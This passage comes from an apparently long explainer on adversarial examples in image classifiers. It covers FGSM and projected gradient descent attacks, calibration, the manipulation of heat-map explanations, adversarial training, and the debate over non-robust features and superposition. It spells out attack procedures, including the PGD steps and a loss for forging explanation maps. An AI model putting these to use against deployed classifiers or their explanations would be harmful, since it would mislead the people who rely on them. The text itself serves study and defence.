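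Random noise lacks this coordination, so most of its contributions to the lead cancel. If every weight has size 0.001 and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 8/255, the lead typically moves by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.012, which is 1/388 of the shift the attack produces. The wrong class's probability would stay within a fraction of a percentage point of 12%.

Goodfellow and colleagues stress that an attack's effect grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on the change to each input stays the same. That is true only if the average size of the weights doesn't shrink. Suppose we double a picture's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four. The model can now produce the same score with a quarter of the weight on each input, so the attack's maximum effect stays the same, while the typical effect of random noise halves. Having many inputs therefore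 explains the gap between attacks and noise better than it explains the strength of the attacks.

A deep network has no single list of weights on its pixels, but for small changes its input gradient plays the same role. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, it caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. A change of that size is easy to see, but the digits stay legible because their pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, the method produced an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% for the wrong labels. It also raised the error rate of a linear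 model for distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The linear account would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had found that this happens even when the networks are trained on separate sets of pictures. If both networks have learned roughly the same weights, changing the pixels in the same directions will mislead both. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by comparing a deep network with two simpler models, using altered digits that both models in each comparison got wrong. A linear model gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near certain stored points, did so 54.3% of the time. They took this as support for a strong linear component but conceded that it didn't explain all the shared errors.

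### Where the linear account falls short

In a linear model, an attack can change the score 16 times as much if the limit on the change to each pixel is 16 times as large. Deep networks don't follow this rule. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet experiment in which the fast gradient sign method gave error rates between 63% and 69% for every limit from 2 to 32. If the scores had kept changing linearly, the error rate should have risen towards 100%.

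The gradient is accurate only near the original picture. A network might give the wrong label after a step of 4/255 and return to the right one after a step of 8/255, so that a single large step passes over the error. Attackers get around this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient each time, a method known as projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the limit.
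2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every input a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If an input has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, for example 40.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss when used as an attack. If networks were linear, the first step would already give the right direction, and recalculating the gradient would not help.

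Linearity doesn't make vulnerability to adversarial perturbations unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays flat around every training picture and still separates the classes, which a linear model can't do. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. The derivation explains how small effects add up in a network with given weights, but not which patterns in the training pictures produced those weights.

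### Why confidence gives no warning

A network can be more confident about an altered picture than it was about the original, as the panda example shows. In the linear example, the wrong class reached 94% at a limit of 8/255, and doubling the limit would raise it to 99.9%. As in the teapot example, softmax only compares the classes on the list and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data.

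Images that resemble nothing show this more clearly. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of images and keeps those that the network labels most confidently. In fewer than 50 rounds, the algorithm produced, for each of the ten digits, static that a network trained on MNIST labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

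ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence in the target class was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. When it evolved regular patterns with repetition and symmetry, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, so extra copies of a feature had counted as extra evidence, though no real object would have so many.

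Random noise can produce confident errors without any search for adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 1,000 images of random noise. It assigned more than 50% probability to some class for 93.4% of them, with an average confidence of 84.4%. About half of these false labels were "frog", and none was "ship" or "horse". An RBF network trained on digits made no such errors on noise, because its scores fall as inputs get farther from the data, but RBF networks are hard to train well on photographs.

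*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem is built into the usual design. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Multiply a picture $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, and from some point on it stays in one region, where every class score has the form

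$$s_c(\alpha x)=\alpha u_c+a_c$$

Unless two classes tie for the largest $u_c$, the gap between the top class and the rest keeps growing as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=10$. Dividing all the scores by a constant only delays this. With a constant of 2, the network reaches 99.3% at $\alpha=20$.

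Real images have limited brightness, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images. They reduced the classifier's confidence on noise by including noise images in training and penalising confident labels for them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the classifier's design by adding a class whose score overtakes the others far from the training data. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

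### Calibration

Confidence can still be informative on ordinary pictures. A network is well calibrated if, among the pictures it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels are right. The usual measure sorts $N$ test pictures into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ pictures, the expected calibration error is

$$ECE=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\big|$$

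If a network's predictions in one confidence bin average 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, its calibration error in that bin is 0.1. The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one constant chosen on held-out images. This changes the network's confidence without changing the label it predicts.

Older networks tended to be overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer ones are underconfident on ImageNet. The newer network ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. But on pictures damaged by strong noise, blur and similar effects, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of EVA, another newer network.

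Other changes in the data can do far more harm. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% for uncorrected networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same classes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and tested them on changes such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. Averaging several models improved calibration on both familiar and changed data. Without averaging, improving calibration on the changed data often made it worse on the familiar data.

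Calibration is an average over a particular set of images, so good calibration on that set doesn't guarantee the same on images that someone has selected or altered. Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on them. An attacker could perturb all 1,000 so that the network mislabels every one, still with 90% confidence, reducing its accuracy at that confidence level from 90% to zero.

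### Moving the heat map while the label stays the same

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet pictures that a small convolutional network had labelled correctly. They searched for changes of up to 8 brightness steps that altered the heat map as much as possible while keeping the label. The network's confidence hardly changed. In a picture of a trailer truck, they shifted the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. The attack worked on the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

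Part of the change would have happened without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 steps, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The map's overall shape stayed much the same, though, whereas the attacks moved its centre. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that random noise on a handwritten digit also changed LIME and occlusion maps considerably but barely changed the class probability.

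*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can choose the new map in advance. If $h$ is the heat map, $h^{t}$ the map the attacker wants and $g$ the network's output, the attack looks for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x')-h^{t}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss penalises differences between the heat map and the target map, and the second penalises changes in the classifier's output. In one example, the attack gave a picture of a dog the heat map of a cat from a different photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 pictures for each of six methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. All the labels stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

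This can't happen to the gradient map of a linear model, because the gradient of its score is its weights for every image. It can happen when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a network recognises horses by computing $\max(x_1,x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how strongly the mane and the legs appear.

| Mane, legs | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
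| 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 |
| 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.495, 0.505 |

Changing each feature by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged but makes two of the methods move all the credit from the mane to the legs. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by images that give the same output. Here that surface has a sharp corner where the mane and leg features are equal, so a tiny move around the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees. A deep ReLU network has very many such corners. Shapley values hardly change in this example because they also count what each feature would contribute without the other.

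For a network with smooth curves in place of corners, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the change. If $p$ and $p_0$ are two pictures with the same output, $d$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda$ is the strongest curvature nearby, their gradient maps (scaled to length 1) satisfy

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\leq|\lambda|\,d$$

This suggests a defence in which each ReLU is replaced with a rounded version when computing the map. In experiments, this largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the label, so a user would have to check that it is still faithful.

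A map can change and still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the change, and that the sensitivity itself has shifted. In the table, too, each gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change. But a doctor who reads the map as the reason for a diagnosis would still be misled, because the map for a nearly identical scan with the same label could highlight a different part of the body.

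### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed pictures. For each batch of training pictures, the computer first looks for perturbations that raise the loss, usually with several steps of projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

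$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{|\delta_j|\leq\epsilon}L_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Old perturbations stop working as the weights change, so the computer has to find new ones throughout training. With 10 attack steps per image, training needs roughly 11 times as many backward passes as usual.

In the linear model, an attack moves the score by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, so with 150,528 weights of 0.001 the lead falls by 4.7 points. With 1,000 weights of 0.02 and the rest zero, it falls by only 0.6. Adversarial training therefore favours the second set of weights, even if the many faint cues lost would have helped on ordinary pictures.

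Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary digits and digits perturbed by the one-step attack. Its error rate under that attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. When it was wrong, it was still 81.4% confident on average. Adding random noise to the training pictures instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%, because random noise almost never resembles an attack.

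Researchers now report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under attack. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank defended networks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack and RobustBench as the reference for the field. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 defended networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for each dataset and the accuracy of the best ordinary network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

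| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attacks changed about a fifth of the labels that these networks had got right. The figures describe the published record as of July 2026, when the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and defences that nobody had submitted could be better. The figures could also overstate the networks' robustness, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no perturbation would change the label.

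The loss in ordinary accuracy, 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, is partly due to the best ordinary networks having different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each defended network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 of its comparisons were between networks of the same design, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons were between networks of only similar design.

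Robust accuracy also covers only the stated kind of change. A network that withstands perturbations of 4/255 may fail at 8/255, or on a picture that isn't close to any photograph. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) started from random noise and followed the gradient towards a chosen class. Adversarially trained networks labelled the resulting images with up to 99.99% confidence, although most of these images still looked like noise.

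## What adversarial perturbations show about the features a model uses

When a change of about one brightness step per colour value turns "panda" into "gibbon", it is tempting to draw a conclusion about the original label as well:

1. A change that people can't see altered the label.
2. So the original label depended on something that people can't see.
3. So the network was right about the panda for a bad reason.

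The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a network answers "horse" whenever the score

$$s=h+50q$$

is positive. Here $h$ measures how clearly the picture shows the outline of a horse, and $q$ measures a faint pattern that no ordinary photograph contains. On ordinary photographs $q$ is 0, so the outline alone determines every label. If the outline gives a score of 3, an attacker who adds the pattern at a strength of −0.1 lowers the score to −2 and changes the label. By the definition used here, the network relies on the pattern, but the pattern did not help to produce any correct label.

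The third statement can fail even when the second is true. If the faint pattern occurred in photographs of horses and nowhere else, a network that used it would also label new photographs correctly. Whether the pattern is a bad reason for the label depends on the task, as it did for the snow behind the wolf.

Most of the research concerns the second statement. Adversarial perturbations might exploit patterns that help a network label ordinary images, or flaws that affect its labels only under attack.

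### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the first possibility. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes and a label $y$ of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

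$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\geq\rho$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every picture, so that for some $\gamma>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push its correlation with the label below zero.

For example, suppose a horse's neck is 190 brightness steps darker than the sky behind it. Suppose also that every second column of pixels is 2 steps brighter than its neighbours in horse pictures and 2 steps darker in ship pictures. Both features predict the label. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps can reduce the contrast at the neck only to 174 steps, but can make the brighter columns 14 steps darker than their neighbours, which indicates a ship. The neck contrast is therefore a robust feature, and the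 column pattern is a non-robust one. If the limit were half a step, the column pattern would also be robust, so whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's limit.

The training loss does not favor the neck over the columns, so Ilyas and colleagues expect ordinary networks to learn both kinds of feature. They tested this with two experiments.

### Removing non-robust features from the training pictures

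Nobody can list the non-robust features in a photograph and delete them. Ilyas and colleagues instead rebuilt the training pictures using an adversarially trained network, which should depend less on such features:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture and record the activations from which the network computes its class scores.
3. Start from a different training picture, chosen at random, and gradually change its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations.
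4. Give the result the label of the picture from step 2, and repeat this for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on ordinary pictures.

The control used the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in step 1. Its pictures mostly resemble the random starting pictures, so their labels look wrong to people. The attacks in the table could change a picture by an overall length of up to 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

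| Training method and pictures | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the training pictures are different. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method or the network's design.

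Later tests make this result look weaker. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8/255. Under these attacks, the network trained on the rebuilt pictures was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a network trained adversarially. Such attacks can have an overall length of 1.74, seven times the limit in the table, so the two results don't contradict each other. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features.

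### Learning from perturbed pictures with wrong labels

The second experiment tests the disputed step more directly. If perturbations only exploit flaws in one network, they should contain nothing that another network could use to classify ordinary pictures.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training picture, choose a wrong class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network choose it.
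3. Replace the correct label with the wrong class. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "frog".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone.
5. Test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes in two ways. In one version, they picked a class at random for each picture. In the other, they shifted every class to the next one on the list, so all dog pictures were assigned to the frog class. The ImageNet pictures came from nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

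| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks were trained only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled, yet they classified many ordinary pictures correctly. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

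With random classes, some of this accuracy may come from visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1 towards the new label. Random labels have no correlation with the original feature, so after the perturbation the average product of feature and label is 0.1. From this weak correlation, a network can learn to associate the visible features of a cat with the label "cat". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear model only on features that provably withstand small perturbations. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random classes.

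With shifted classes, Goh's model reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The visible features of a dog consistently go with the label "frog" in this setup, so a network that learns them will mislabel ordinary dogs. The 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new network gave the shifted label, the one that goes with the visible features, to 16.2% of the ordinary test pictures, far fewer than it labelled correctly. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of the pictures and the shifted label to 65.5%.

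These results partly support the second statement. Ordinary networks respond to patterns that people can't see, and these patterns predict labels. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the original network depended on them for any particular correct label. The dog's shape may also have given the network enough evidence.

### Whether an invisible pattern is a bad reason

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-class version of the experiment on five kinds of medical images, each 32 by 32 pixels. A network trained only on the perturbed images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy could again come from visible features.

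They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on test images from the original source and on copies altered by blur, noise, changed contrast and similar damage. Each figure is the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Task and training | Original test pictures | Damaged copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
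| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

If every future picture came from the same source, avoiding non-robust features would lower accuracy by ten or more percentage points on these two tasks. If the pictures might be blurred or noisy, relying on those features could do much more harm. A pattern that is a useful feature in one hospital can therefore be a shortcut in another. Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't train the ordinary networks on damaged pictures, which might have narrowed the gap.

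Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a set of ordinary test pictures on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. The existence of such a set is weak evidence for this explanation by itself, because any two different networks will each correctly classify some pictures that the other gets wrong.

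In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful across different ways of training. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from the first experiment and trained networks on each in four ways. One used labels. The other three learned from the pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches, and a linear classifier then predicted the labels from the networks' activations. Networks trained on the robust version kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the original pictures gave. With the non-robust version, the worst method kept only 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

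That doesn't change which features a classifier trained with labels relies on. The non-robust features in this test also came from a network trained with labels, so one would expect other methods to use them less.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful features. He trained one ResNet-18 as the network to attack and ten more from different random starts. He looked for perturbations that made the first network choose the target class while the other ten kept the correct label. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones. Its last two columns show how a new network labelled ordinary test pictures when the experiment was repeated with shifted classes.

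| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a newly trained network | Correct labels after training on them | Shifted labels after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made for, but they didn't fool other networks, and training on them didn't help other networks classify ordinary pictures. They resemble the pattern $q$ in the opening example. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network gave shifted labels more often than correct ones, unlike in Ilyas and colleagues' version. The balance between visible and invisible patterns evidently depends on how the perturbations are computed.

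Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features, as he understood the term. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a rule based on brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixel values by 0.01 was then enough to change its answer for almost every test picture. When he stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Brightness was the only thing in the pictures that predicted the label, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

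In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They also counted Nakkiran's result in their favour. In their own data, the network designs that learned most from the perturbed pictures were also the ones the perturbations fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit that trend, since they fool no other network and networks learn nothing from them.

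Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a network only on unaltered pictures with wrong labels, and it still classified ordinary pictures correctly more often than guessing would. He sees the experiment with perturbed pictures as one case of a network learning from another network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such errors reveal features. If a mediocre network labels green pictures "frog", a new network trained on its mistakes learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true. On this reading, both results have the same explanation, and the features differ only in how visible they are.

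Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of perturbation is. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbed images also changed the outputs of four others, trained from different random starts. If those outputs hardly changed, they counted the perturbation as a bug. A sizeable share of the perturbations from weak attacks on an ordinary network were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed features that all the networks shared.

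When the experimenters slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the perturbed pictures, ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95% of the time. The bugs, which were designed not to fool other networks, were more fragile, and the attacked network returned to the correct label for 86% of those pictures. Classifying perturbations by whether they fool other networks depends on the assumption that whatever several networks share is a useful pattern in the data, but networks with the same design could also share a flaw.

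### Many weak interferences

A shared flaw of this kind could come from superposition. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

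Interference is the sum of what other features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with "gibbon face" by 0.05, and readings below 0.5 have no effect. An ordinary picture might activate four of the 200 at full strength, which adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, too little to have an effect. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real gibbon face at full strength. If the 200 features moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the reading would typically change by only 0.07.

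This resembles the earlier calculation for a linear model, with features in place of pixels, and an attacker can repeat it in every layer. But here the correct label of the original picture need not have depended on any invisible pattern. All 201 features could be sensible ones, such as fur, ears and branches, and the attack would still succeed because of how the network stores them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to recover them. Such a model stores more features when each one is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition,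 and an adversarially trained model had half the average overlap between features of an ordinary one.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and took a larger reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The error was lower for networks trained against stronger attacks. Perturbed images also activated more autoencoder features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351.

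They could not run the most important test, changing the superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. Their ResNet-18 results show that adversarial training affects the indirect measure, but not that superposition causes the vulnerability. They consider superposition a major factor, possibly the main one, and acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that test by controlling the number of dimensions. In a simple artificial task, all 1,000 attacks failed when the network had as many dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps.

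They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. In one example, a perturbation that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They predicted such side effects from the overlaps between the classes' weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes in the last layer can't fully explain why attacks work.

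Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that their measurements on image classifiers are correlations and don't test features in the middle layers.

### Joining the two accounts

A network could be vulnerable both because it uses non-robust features and because it stores them in superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects these two explanations using Gorton and Lewis's toy model. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong to represent robust features and 70 faint to represent non-robust ones, then trained the model with and without perturbations.

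The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four settings Elimadi tested. The ordinary model kept all 100 features at two of those settings. His explanation is that adversarial training makes a model lose its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition.

The result is neat partly because of the task's setup. The model's loss was the squared error in rebuilding the features, and the strong features were 30 times as strong as the faint ones. Losing a faint feature therefore raised the loss about 900 times less than losing a strong one, and any extra pressure on the model would make it drop the faint ones first. The toy model also has no labels, so its "non-robust" features don't predict anything. Whether real classifiers lose features in the same way is still unknown.

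### Shortcuts that survive an attack

All these accounts concern why small changes alter labels. Any of them could be true of a network whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

| The label depends on | Withstands small perturbations | Fails under small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | The network uses strong contrasts in the animal's outline | The network uses the outline, but has bugs or overlapping features |
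| A shortcut | The network uses a large, bright watermark | The network uses faint traces of JPEG compression |

An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps can't hide a watermark that is 100 steps brighter than its surroundings. A network that labels pictures "horse" by this watermark could therefore keep almost all its accuracy under attack without recognising horses. Nakkiran's black and white squares show the opposite case, where the network had only a sensible feature to learn but a tiny change still fooled it.

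Adversarial training can even increase the use of shortcuts. In the earlier example, a shortcut is 4 or −4 and matches the label in 90% of pictures, while another feature is 1 or −1 and always matches. If an attacker can move each by 2, the attack reverses the sign of the reliable feature every time but never that of the shortcut. Under attack, a classifier that uses only the shortcut is right 90% of the time and one that uses only the reliable feature is always wrong, so training on perturbed pictures would favour the shortcut.

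*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports this effect in real networks. In tests on five datasets, including Waterbirds, its twenty adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. Its theoretical analysis agrees with the example. When the attack is limited in how much it can change each input value, adversarial training increases reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut is larger in scale than the real feature. When the limit is on the overall length of the change, the shortcut doesn't have to be larger for reliance on it to increase. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found exceptions to the harm when the attacks used in training were small.

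A network that resists attack can still rely on meaningless cues, as the adversarially trained network that Carter and colleagues tested still overinterpreted images. So neither high robust accuracy nor a successful attack is evidence of whether a network uses sensible features or a shortcut.

### The heat maps of adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks tend to produce gradient maps that are easier to read. Mouton and colleagues show maps for a CT slice of a right kidney. The adversarially trained network's map was concentrated on anatomy relevant to the kidney and changed little after a small perturbation, while the ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly. Stevinson and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also found more meaningful gradients in adversarially trained networks.

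Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model of two classes. Each feature has opposite averages in the two classes, and its best weight is its average in one class divided by its variance. Suppose an animal's outline has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, while a faint pattern has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The two predict the label equally well, but their weights are 1 and 10. Since the gradient of a linear model is its weights, the map gives the faint pattern ten times the score of the outline.

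Adversarial training acts roughly as if every feature had extra variance. If it adds 1 to both variances, the weights become 1/2 = 0.5 for the outline and 0.1/1.01 = 0.099 for the pattern, so the map now mostly shows the outline.

Both maps are faithful because each gives the exact effect of a small change on its own classifier. The second is more readable because adversarial training produced a different classifier, so its map can't explain the first classifier's labels. A hospital that already uses an ordinary network couldn't train a robust copy and use the copy's maps to explain the original's diagnoses to doctors.

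For deep networks, a map's readability is even weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of large changes to the image. An edge detector also draws neat outlines, without using the network. Mouton and colleagues compared how the maps looked, but didn't test whether they predicted the effect of covering the kidney. Even if a map shows the kidney clearly, the network could also rely on other parts of the scan, because the gradient can miss features that are stronger than necessary.

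Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as networks rely on non-robust features. For an ordinary network that uses such features, a faithful map should look partly like noise, so a method that always produces a tidy outline must be omitting some of the features the network uses.
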